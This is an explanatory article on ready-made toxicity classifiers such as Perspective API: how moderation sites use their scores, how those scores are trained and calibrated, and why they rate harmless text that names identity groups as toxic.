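# The limits of ready-made toxicity detectors: unexplained scores and errors on speech about and by identity groups

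## What toxicity detectors are and how moderators use them

A toxicity detector is a trained classifier: a program that has learned, from many comments that people labelled by hand, to take a new piece of text and return a score for how likely readers are to find it toxic, which means roughly rude or hostile enough to spoil a conversation. News sites, forums and game companies use these scores to decide which of their users' comments need attention. Most of them do not build the classifier themselves. They take a ready-made one from a company or an open-source project and run it as supplied, without retraining it on their own rules or their own comments. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, in this case over the internet.)

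### From comment to decision

Suppose a reader posts a comment on a newspaper's website. Before the comment appears, the site's software sends the text to a toxicity detector. With Perspective, the software also sends a list of attributes to score and receives a number between 0 and 1 for each. The main attribute is toxicity, and the others include severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gives two examples, a friendly greeting that gets a low toxicity score and another comment that gets 0.9. After receiving the scores, the site compares one of them with a threshold it chose in advance and acts on the comment if the score is higher.

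The detector only produces a score, and the site decides how to use it. Coral is a commenting system that nearly 50 publishers were using by 2021, including the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Coral's *Toxic Comments* sets the default threshold at 0.8. If a comment scores above that, Coral warns the author that it may be toxic and lets them revise it. A revised comment that scores below 0.8 appears as normal. If the revision still scores too high, Coral withholds it and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score next to the text and accepts or rejects the comment. A comment that scores 0.79 never enters the queue this way, however nasty it is, so the threshold largely determines which comments a moderator reviews.

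Other sites use the same score to trigger different actions. ThemeHouse's forum add-on lets an administrator choose between notifying the author, sending the post to a moderation queue and blocking it outright, according to its manual, *Google Perspective Integration Options*. The gaming platform FACEIT used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator (Jigsaw, 2021). The New York Times also had a tool that helped moderators approve the comments most likely to pass a manual review. This saves moderators a lot of reading, but abuse with a low score can be published with little scrutiny. Jigsaw also built Tune, a browser extension that let readers use a dial to hide toxic comments from themselves without removing them from the websites.

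Jigsaw published some results from these customers in a press release. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40 percent of users changed their comment after a warning. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut its human moderation by 60 percent, and FACEIT saw 20 percent fewer toxic messages. It is unclear how much these figures establish, since an edited comment is not necessarily kinder. OpenWeb, another commenting platform, looked at how people edited their comments and found that 44.7 percent replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment. Nearly half did something else, and some of them may have only respelled the offending word.

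### Toxicity, hate speech and identity terms

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower in that it attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, but wider in that it can do so in any tone.

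The two overlap, but each can occur without the other. Jigsaw's own example of a toxic comment, in documentation that a developer quoted on GitHub, is "You are an idiot", with a score of 0.8. That comment is rude but doesn't attack anyone's race or religion. An invented comment, "I wish Muslims well, but a school is safer without them on the staff", is politely worded and contains no insult or swear word, yet it demeans people for their religion. Whether it is also toxic in Jigsaw's sense depends on the reader. A Muslim teacher might well leave the discussion, while another reader might notice nothing rude.

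Some suppliers use separate categories for hate speech and other offensive content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) limits "hate" to content about protected groups and classifies hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has a "Toxic" category for rude or disrespectful content and a "Derogatory" category for harmful comments about identity. However, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers repeatedly used Perspective's toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that toxicity might differ from what they were studying.

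An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". These words appear in hate speech, but also in news reports, policy arguments and people's descriptions of themselves, so their presence is weak evidence of abuse. Even so, Perspective at first tended to give high scores to comments that contained them.

### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong in two directions, and the usual measures are easiest to see with a small example. Imagine 100 comments. Human readers have judged 20 of them abusive and 80 harmless, and a detector has scored them all as follows (the numbers are invented):

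| Toxicity score | Abusive comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 12 | 4 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.5 or lower | 3 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the site flags the 16 comments in the top row, four of which are harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the site flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is the share of abusive comments that it misses, here 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. If the site lowers its threshold to 0.5, it catches five more abusive comments and the false negative rate drops to 15 percent, but it also flags twelve more harmless ones and the false positive rate rises to 20 percent. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the site needs a detector that better separates abusive comments from harmless ones.

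AUC ("area under the curve") measures that separation without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one abusive and one harmless comment. The abusive comment is in a higher row in 1,232 pairs, a lower row in 68, and the same row in 300. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUC of (1,232 + 150) / 1,600, or about 0.86.

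An AUC of 0.86 can make a detector seem more reliable than it is, for two reasons. First, abuse is often rarer than one comment in five. In 2017, moderators at the New York Times were reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of those were abusive and that the detector had the same error rates as in the table at a threshold of 0.8. It would flag about 330 abusive comments and about 520 harmless ones, so most of the comments in the moderators' queue would be harmless. Second, an overall error rate averages over very different comments. Suppose ten of the 80 harmless comments in the table mentioned gay people, and three of the four false alarms were among those ten. The false positive rate would then be 30 percent for comments about gay people and less than 2 percent for the rest, while the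 overall rate would still be 5 percent.

Jigsaw warned customers against automated moderation because of errors on this scale. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, said "the models make too many errors" and suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, or to give authors a second opinion on what they were writing. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), a study by Rieder and Skop that draws on interviews with people involved in the project, reports that Jigsaw's later documentation listed two "uses to avoid". The first was fully automated moderation, because machine-learning models will always make some mistakes. The second was character judgment, where a site attaches the scores to a user's profile, which Jigsaw considered a privacy problem. Other suppliers give similar advice. OpenAI's *Moderation*, for example, tells developers to treat scores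 as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Customers did not always keep to it, and a company that supplies scores has little control over how they are used. ThemeHouse's option to block a post involves no moderator. FACEIT's case is more arguable because banned players could appeal to a human, but those who did not appeal got no human judgment. Jigsaw nevertheless presented FACEIT in its press release as an example of Perspective helping human moderators.

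### Perspective's rise and closure

Perspective grew out of work on harassment. Rieder and Skop trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a campaign of online abuse against women in the video-game world. The group concluded that abuse silences people or makes them give up on conversations. It could cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 27 percent of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. This concern probably explains why Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a person is likely to leave a conversation.

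Wikipedia and The New York Times supplied much of the early material. Wikipedia's comments came from talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and paid crowd workers rated them for toxicity. The Times shared 16 million comments dating back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had used when they rejected one. The paper had a practical interest because its staff read every comment before publication, which limited comments to about 10 percent of its articles. By February 2021, when Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, the paper's community editor said the tool had helped increase the number of articles open to comments by about a third.

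By then, Perspective was also used to develop language models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for it, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its users in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. Developers prompted a model with unfinished sentences designed to elicit toxic text, sent the completions to Perspective, and treated the scores as a measure of how toxic the model was. Some also scored the training data and removed text that was rated toxic.

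Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons why Perspective spread so widely. It was always free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and eventually covered 18 languages. Because it took plain text and returned a single number, researchers could score millions of comments with little preparation. The timing also helped, since it launched in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. According to the survey, the names of Google, Wikimedia and the New York Times gave it credibility before anyone had validated it for the role it came to play. Once well-known benchmarks had adopted Perspective, anyone who wanted to compare new results with old ones had to use it too.

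The same survey gives the best available picture of how far this went in research. Hartmann and colleagues searched systematically for papers that use or study Perspective and found 241. Eighteen were critiques of the tool. They sorted the other 223 by use:

- 83 treated Perspective as a baseline, that is, as a system to test or to compare with another detector;
- 61 used it to evaluate language models;
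- 50 used it to measure online discourse in social science;
- 29 used it to filter data for training language models.

The last three groups, 140 papers in all, used Perspective as their measuring instrument. If it misjudges some kind of comment, the error carries over into a finding about public debate or a model's safety score, and the paper may show no sign of it. The survey argues that researchers should own the instruments they depend on, and it concedes that its critique may understate the situations where Perspective worked well. It adds that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that this doesn't show it was worse than closed tools that outsiders couldn't inspect.

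In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own mission is moving on to new challenges. It offers customers no direct help with migration. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to score new texts with Perspective or check old scores, so Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets.

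### What remains on offer

Several other ready-made detectors remain available. Unitary publishes Detoxify as free, downloadable code, and its *Detoxify endpoints* also describes a hosted version. Detoxify was trained on the comment collections that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, accepts text and images, and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. Google Cloud's text moderation service scores 16 categories, some of which, like "Health" and "Politics", are just topics that a customer may find sensitive. Amazon still offers toxicity detection in its text-analysis service, Comprehend. Three other Comprehend features closed to new customers on 30 April 2026, but the rest of the service is unaffected, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. Microsoft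 will retire its older Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at several levels of severity.

Some sites that give up Perspective may replace it with a general language model, which can judge a post against written instructions, rather than with another detector of the same type. On the support forum of Discourse, a widely used program for running online communities, a user asked whether the answer was now to switch to such models, and the reply was yes.

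## How a toxicity score is made and why it carries no reason

A toxicity detector scores a post using only what it learned from labelled examples, whereas a language model that follows written instructions can compare the post with a rule. To produce Perspective's scores, Jigsaw paid people to label comments, trained a neural network to predict the labels, and rescaled the network's output. The network learned from the labels but not from people's reasons for choosing them.

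### Labelling the comments

Rieder and Skop reconstructed the early labelling process from material Jigsaw had published. Jigsaw hired workers on Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them comments from Wikipedia's talk pages and elsewhere. The workers used a short definition and eight examples to rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw tested them beforehand on comments with set answers. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label.

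Jigsaw later described the label as a proportion. ModsysML's *Google*, notes that a moderation-software project copied from Jigsaw's documentation, gives the example of a comment that six of ten raters tag as toxic, which gets a label of 0.6. Where Jigsaw had few comments in a language, it machine-translated labelled English ones, so the label on a Polish sentence could reflect raters' judgments of the English original. Some of Jigsaw's public datasets keep less detail about the ratings. In one, a multilingual set of Wikipedia comments distributed by Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, the label is only the majority's yes or no, so a comment that six of ten raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did.

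The raters also worked from a different definition than the one Jigsaw gave its customers. Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. Under the rating instructions, it was enough for a comment to be rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The comment "that critic is an idiot" under a film review is rude, but few readers would leave over it, so it is toxic by the instructions and arguably not by the definition. A polite comment that drives Muslim readers away is also toxic by the instructions, but it might not meet the published definition because it isn't rude. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the network therefore learned from labels that don't match the definition its users read.

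Both versions require raters to guess how other people will behave, which is hard. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds and found that those people then spent less time on social media. Toxic posts evidently keep some readers there, even if they drive others away.

Raters also saw each comment without the conversation it came from. "Go back to where you came from" is abuse in reply to an immigrant but a friendly wish under a report about a footballer who may rejoin his first club, and a rater who sees only the sentence has to guess which it is. Jigsaw later labelled Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million comments from news sites, and according to TensorFlow's *Civil Comments*, those raters couldn't see the comment that each one answered either. Perspective's software had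 a field where a site could send the surrounding conversation, but according to the copied documentation, its contents had no effect on the score.

In an experiment by Jigsaw, summarised in its *Research*, context made some posts seem more toxic and others less, and many labels flipped when raters couldn't see it. However, giving classifiers the context didn't seem to make them more accurate. This partly justifies Jigsaw's decision to leave context out, but a harmless reply can still get a high score.

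### Training the network

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the network a comment, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this over millions of comments. The network can use any pattern in the text that helps it predict the label, including patterns that no rater would give as a reason.

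The network works on numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. Jigsaw's earliest experiments counted the words in a comment. By the time Rieder and Skop examined Perspective, it used word embeddings, which replace each word with a long list of numbers learned from the words that appear around it in a very large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so a network that has learned about "moron" can roughly estimate the toxicity of "imbecile". Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", where certain words or combinations of words add to the score.

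Jigsaw then turned to BERT, a larger type of language model that interprets each word using the words around it. BERT took a lot of computing power to run on live traffic, so Jigsaw used it to train a smaller network. Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Lost in Distillation*. They trained a BERT model on about three million human-labelled comments and other data, then had it score another 28 million comments. The smaller network learned from both these scores and the human labels, so most of its training examples carried BERT's estimate of how people would label them.

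The smaller network did as well as its teacher on ordinary news comments. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases built to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the teacher. One of the widest gaps was on harmless sentences that negate a hostile phrase, such as "I would never call them vermin" (an invented example). The smaller network detects sequences of two to six word pieces, which may be why it did badly when the meaning of a phrase depended on the rest of the sentence.

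The last published design is in Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. It has no fixed vocabulary. The model, a Charformer, takes in text as bytes, the small units in which a computer stores characters, and works out for itself which groups of bytes belong together:

1. At each position in the text, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
2. It gives each block a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
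3. It blends the blocks according to their weights, and then shortens the sequence by half.
4. It passes the result through 28 layers, in each of which every position can draw on every other.

This leaves a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole comment. The final step, in simplified form, is

toxicity = σ(w · h),

where h is the list, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 768 numbers. There isn't one for "contains an insult" or "aimed at a religious group" that a moderator could look up afterwards.

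Lees and colleagues first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, half of it from web pages and half from a store of 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. The design helped mainly outside standard English. On English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the AUC rose only from 0.974 to 0.977, but the byte-based model held up better than its rivals on words disguised by swapping letters for symbols. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages, while English still used the older system. Criticism of Perspective's English scores from before 2022 therefore concerns a different model.

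Jigsaw then rescaled the raw output. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, report that it used isotonic regression. This method orders labelled comments by raw output and fits a curve that never falls, mapping each raw value to the share of comments at that level that are toxic. A comment therefore never scores above one that had a higher raw output. Jigsaw never published the full details, but Vidgen and colleagues understood the main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever Jigsaw replaced the model.

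### Where the reasons go

Suppose ten raters read the invented comment "Typical council parasite, get a real job". Two object to the word "parasite", two to the contempt for public employees in general, one thinks it would make the council worker leave the discussion, and one finds it unreasonable. The other four see ordinary grumbling, so the label is 0.6. Another comment, in which six of ten raters object to the same swear word, also gets 0.6. The network is trained to predict the same score for both, although the raters objected for different reasons.

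Jigsaw also had the early raters tick boxes for five of Perspective's other attributes, such as insult and threat. The raters did not mark the offending words, name the target or write down what they took the comment to imply, at least in the process that Rieder and Skop describe.

More tick-boxes would probably not have produced an agreed reason. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and to tick what kind of toxicity they saw. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they ticked the same set of categories only 0.4 percent of the time. That is a strict test, because five people had to agree on five boxes. But the typical group of raters also scored only 0.10 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement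 where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. People agreed more about whether a comment was toxic than about why. Recording their reasons would often have left several competing ones for a single comment, a problem that averaging avoids by discarding them all.

The detector also applies no written rule when it scores a comment. A moderator who deletes a comment can point to the site's ban on personal attacks. Perspective was never given the site's rules, so a newspaper that decided to allow insults against politicians would still get the same scores. Even Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity influenced the scores only through the labels that raters assigned after reading it.

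The separate attribute scores partly make up for the missing reason. A moderator who sees 0.9 for "threat" knows more than one who sees only 0.9 for toxicity. But the attributes are predicted alongside toxicity and aren't used to calculate it, so a high insult score doesn't establish that an insult raised the toxicity score. A high identity-attack score doesn't show which group the comment attacks or in which words. If a comment scores 0.85 for toxicity and low on everything else, the attributes don't help the moderator find the reason. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw defined each attribute in one sentence, without explaining how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete.

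Perspective also offered models that Jigsaw trained on tags from New York Times moderators, and their scores came closer to being reasons. The tags marked a comment as, for example, an attack on the author, an attack on another commenter, spam, or incoherent. The moderators were professionals applying one publication's standards. But Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried only the tag "inflammatory", and that the paper would probably have used finer tags if it had known what they would be for. Jigsaw also trained a catch-all model to predict whether the Times would reject a comment for any reason. Other news outlets used this model to pick out good comments, so they relied on the Times's judgment without having the reasons for it.

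Perspective could score each sentence of a longer comment separately on some attributes. This helps a moderator find the bad passage, but it does nothing for a one-sentence comment and may mislead when two sentences are harmless apart and nasty together. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. If so, an insult past that point had no effect on the score. Researchers can estimate how much each word moved a score, but these estimates also only point to a place in the text.

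### What a score of 0.9 means

Jigsaw's score represents the share of people who would consider a comment toxic. The documentation that ModsysML copied describes a comment with a score of 0.9 as one that nine in ten people would consider toxic, and the passage that a developer quoted on GitHub explains a score of 0.8 the same way. This fits how Jigsaw made the labels. A higher score therefore doesn't mean a worse comment, though people often read it that way. For example, a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a threat that half the readers take for a joke.

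Even so, a prediction of 0.6 can come about in two ways. Readers may be split six to four over a comment, and the network may have predicted this correctly. Or readers might all agree about the comment, but the network can't determine whether they would find it toxic. Training pushes the output toward the average of the possible answers, so this comment can also get 0.6. Jigsaw used both senses in the same documentation, which refers to nine people in ten but also describes scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones "about which the model is uncertain".

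Hartmann and colleagues reject the nine-in-ten reading of a 0.9 score. They argue that the score does not correspond to how common toxic comments are, how severe they are, or how far raters agree. Their main evidence, from Jigsaw's technical documentation, is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. On their account, 0.9 expresses the model's confidence on a hypothetical website with that same proportion of toxic comments.

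This matters because real comment sections contain far less toxic material. Suppose the rescaling is accurate on the balanced collection, so that 90 percent of the comments there that score about 0.9 are toxic. Suppose also that toxic and harmless comments each get the same spread of scores on a real site as in the collection, and only the mix differs. Among 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments from the collection, suppose 100 in total score about 0.9. Ninety of those are toxic and ten are harmless, so 9 percent of toxic comments and 1 percent of harmless comments get that score.

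On a site where 2 percent of comments are toxic, 10,000 comments include 200 toxic ones and 9,800 harmless ones. About 18 of the toxic comments and 98 of the harmless ones will score about 0.9. A comment with that score therefore has about a 16 percent chance of being toxic (18 in 116).

The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A score s that is right at 50 percent prevalence gives odds of s/(1 − s). Multiplying these by the odds that a random comment on the site is toxic gives the odds that the scored comment is toxic. For a score of 0.9 and a prevalence of 2 percent, the result is 9 × 0.02/0.98, or odds of about 0.18, which is again a chance of about 16 percent. The table gives the chance that a comment is toxic for other values, under the same assumptions.

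| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10 percent toxic | 2 percent toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 67% |

These figures apply to comments at a given score, and the chance is higher across all comments above that score. The order of the comments also stays the same, so a moderator can still sensibly start at the top of the queue. But it would be wrong to tell someone whose comment scored 0.9 that nine in ten readers would object.

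Two studies compared the scores with human judgments, and both found the scores too high. Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.9 million tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election, sampled 1,000 evenly across Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators label each one. Perspective separated toxic from non-toxic tweets well, with an AUC of 0.90. But a tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 20 percent chance of being called toxic by most annotators. The table shows that a 10 percent prevalence of toxicity could produce a gap this large by itself. The definition may also have contributed, because these annotators used Jigsaw's published "and" definition, which is stricter than the instructions Jigsaw's own raters had.

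The error affects counts of abuse. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received two toxic tweets at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. Vidgen and colleagues showed that researchers can correct the scale by labelling a sample of their own data and fitting a new curve. On tweets held back for testing, this cut the average squared error of the scores from 0.25 to 0.06. But labelling takes people and time, and customers chose a ready-made detector partly to avoid that work.

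Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap with a much larger group of raters. They counted a comment as toxic if the median of its five ratings was at least "moderately toxic". By that standard, 51 percent of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher were toxic (a caption in the same paper gives 45 percent), as were 37 percent of those between 0.8 and 0.9. More comments would have counted as toxic if the bar had been "slightly toxic". Still, Coral's default threshold is 0.8, and these raters would have found most of the comments just above it acceptable or only slightly toxic.

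The researchers also examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far higher than people did. Swearing that nobody minded caused the gap in 82 percent of them. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though all five raters found it not at all toxic. Spelling also affected the score. "nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, and the same words with spaces scored 0.93. A site that receives only the number can't tell a compliment containing a swear word from an attack.

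### Whose judgment the score predicts

Whether nine people in ten would call a comment toxic also depends on which people are asked. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, only 15 percent of the comments got the same rating from all five participants who rated them. This overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose more comments from the middle of Perspective's scale, where opinions differ most. But some of the disagreement was related to participants' traits and experiences. With other traits held equal, the odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not important, and 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content. The odds were about a fifth lower for people who had only seen others attacked.

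Jigsaw, summarising a study that appears to be by its own researchers, Goyal and colleagues (2022), reports that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity. Hartmann and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2022) for the related finding that annotators' demographics and beliefs affect what they label toxic in contested cases. An average over raters therefore depends on who the raters were. If three of ten raters are gay and only those three object to a remark, the label is 0.3, and a site with a threshold of 0.8 will publish the remark. A different group of ten could give the same remark a label of 0.8.

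Jigsaw didn't publish who its raters were, so outsiders can measure a skew in Perspective's scores but can't trace it to the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues mention, for example, that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Outside researchers can't tell whether German raters were stricter, German comments were ruder, or something went wrong in training.

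One response is to let each reader set their own threshold, as Jigsaw's Tune extension did. Kumar and colleagues tested this by predicting which comments each participant would rather not see. The best single threshold for everyone predicted this correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with an average of 68 percent for personal thresholds. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments. Separate thresholds for groups, such as age bands or religious and non-religious people, helped much less. Even a personal threshold only moves the cut-off along a single scale based on other people's judgments, so someone who minds slurs but not swearing can't use it to express that preference.

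### Scores that changed without notice

The score for a given text could also change over time because Jigsaw regularly retrained Perspective, and users couldn't ask for an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told subscribers that it couldn't notify them of every one. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts.

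Pozzobon and colleagues ran their main test on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages that researchers use to test language models. Its creators had split each sentence in two, with the first half as a prompt for a model to complete, and published the Perspective scores in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had dropped from above 0.5 to below it, and only 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49 percent fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 percent. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 in 2020 to about 5,200 in the rescoring.

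Some of these changes were probably improvements. Many of the texts no longer rated toxic contained words like "black" and "white", which Perspective had tended to score too high. But even an improvement can make a comparison misleading if it is unannounced. Researchers who proposed a new way to make language models less toxic often scored their own model's output but copied rival methods' scores from earlier papers. If Perspective had become more lenient in between, the new method looked better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the average score of the worst outputs from one such method, UDDIA, fell from 0.33 to 0.24 within months of publication, although the outputs were the same.

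The same thing happened on HELM, a widely used benchmark that at the time ranked 37 language models. Its maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs in April 2023. Thirteen models got a different result on the main toxicity measure, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its outputs scored as toxic fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. The differences were often small, and the least toxic models hardly moved, but HELM was only about six months old when the outputs were rescored.

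Jigsaw's rescaling was supposed to prevent some of this by keeping a threshold of 0.8 useful from one model to the next. It could do so only on average, for comments like those Jigsaw used to fit the curve. An individual comment's score could still change between models. A site with a threshold of 0.8 might hold back a comment one month and publish an identical one the next, without changing its rules or being able to tell either author why.

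Hartmann and colleagues describe a further problem, which stable versions wouldn't solve. It arose when Perspective both filtered a model's training data and graded the finished model. If Perspective wrongly scored some harmless way of speaking as toxic, the filter removed it, the model learned to avoid it, and the grade went up. The test couldn't reveal the mistake because it used the same detector. Researchers would have needed human labels, or at least a separate detector, to notice.

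They want any successor to have citable versions, a stated scope, and a score that reflects how much people agree. They think no current classifier has even the first two. Someone who downloads Detoxify can keep the same copy for years, but it still depends on Jigsaw's labels. A developer who requests the "latest" model from OpenAI's moderation endpoint may get a different one from month to month.

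## Why naming a group raises the score

Early toxicity detectors gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high score, although it is harmless and most of Jigsaw's raters would presumably have labelled it so. People who attack gay people often use the word "gay", so it appeared far more often in the abusive comments Jigsaw used for training than in the harmless ones. The network learned to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse.

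### The public tests of 2017

In 2017, Wired used Perspective's scores for 92 million comments to map how toxic online commenters were in different parts of the United States. Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, typed sentences into Perspective to see which ones it would score as toxic. According to Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), "I am a gay black woman" scored 87 percent. The AI Incident Database's *High-Toxicity Assessed on Text Involving Women and Minority Groups* gives a score of 20 percent for "I am a man". Violet Blue, who wrote the Engadget article, got 77 percent for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 89 percent for "I am a black sex worker". "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95 percent, though it names no identity group.

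Pairs of sentences that differ in one word are better evidence, because nothing else can explain the difference. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on the blog of an open database of word meanings, gives several:

| Sentence | Score | Changed word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% | Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% | Mexican | 29% |
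| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% | Islam | 66% |

None of these sentences would reach a threshold of 0.8, but "I am a gay black woman" would. A site using Coral's default setting would have prompted the writer to reconsider it.

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that it expected false positives. Jigsaw later told ConceptNet's blogger that the system's vocabulary included names typical of white Americans but not names like "DeShawn", which scored higher because of how the system handled unknown words. That may well be true, but a commenter called DeShawn would still have got the higher score.

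### How a name becomes evidence

An unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that the sentence about a gay black woman scored high because comments with such phrases often contained swear words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), written by Jigsaw researchers, gives figures that support a similar explanation. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, with 127,820 used for training and 31,866 for testing. Of the test comments, 9.6 percent were toxic.

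Bayes' rule combines these three numbers into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

In every 100,000 comments, 9,600 are toxic, and 3 percent of those, or 288, contain "gay". The word appears in 500 comments altogether, so 57.6 percent of the comments containing it are toxic. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted the comments directly and found almost the same share, 57.4 percent of the 868 comments containing "gay".

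The same calculation gives very different results for other words. The frequencies below are from Dixon and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
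| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is approximate. Zhang and colleagues counted, for example, 34.4 percent for "homosexual" and 13.1 percent for "black".

The raters may have labelled the comments correctly. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, explains that Jigsaw audited the labels and found them correct. The training data had too few harmless comments that named the same groups. The lesson also claims that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. In the Wikipedia data, this is true of comments containing "gay" but not of those containing "Muslim" or "black".

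The word "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, based on counts by Zhang and colleagues. If half of all comments were toxic, about 93 percent of those containing the word would be toxic. Jigsaw reportedly set Perspective's scale on a collection that was half toxic. A detector that based its score only on the word "gay" could therefore score comments containing it above 0.9 and still be accurate on that collection.

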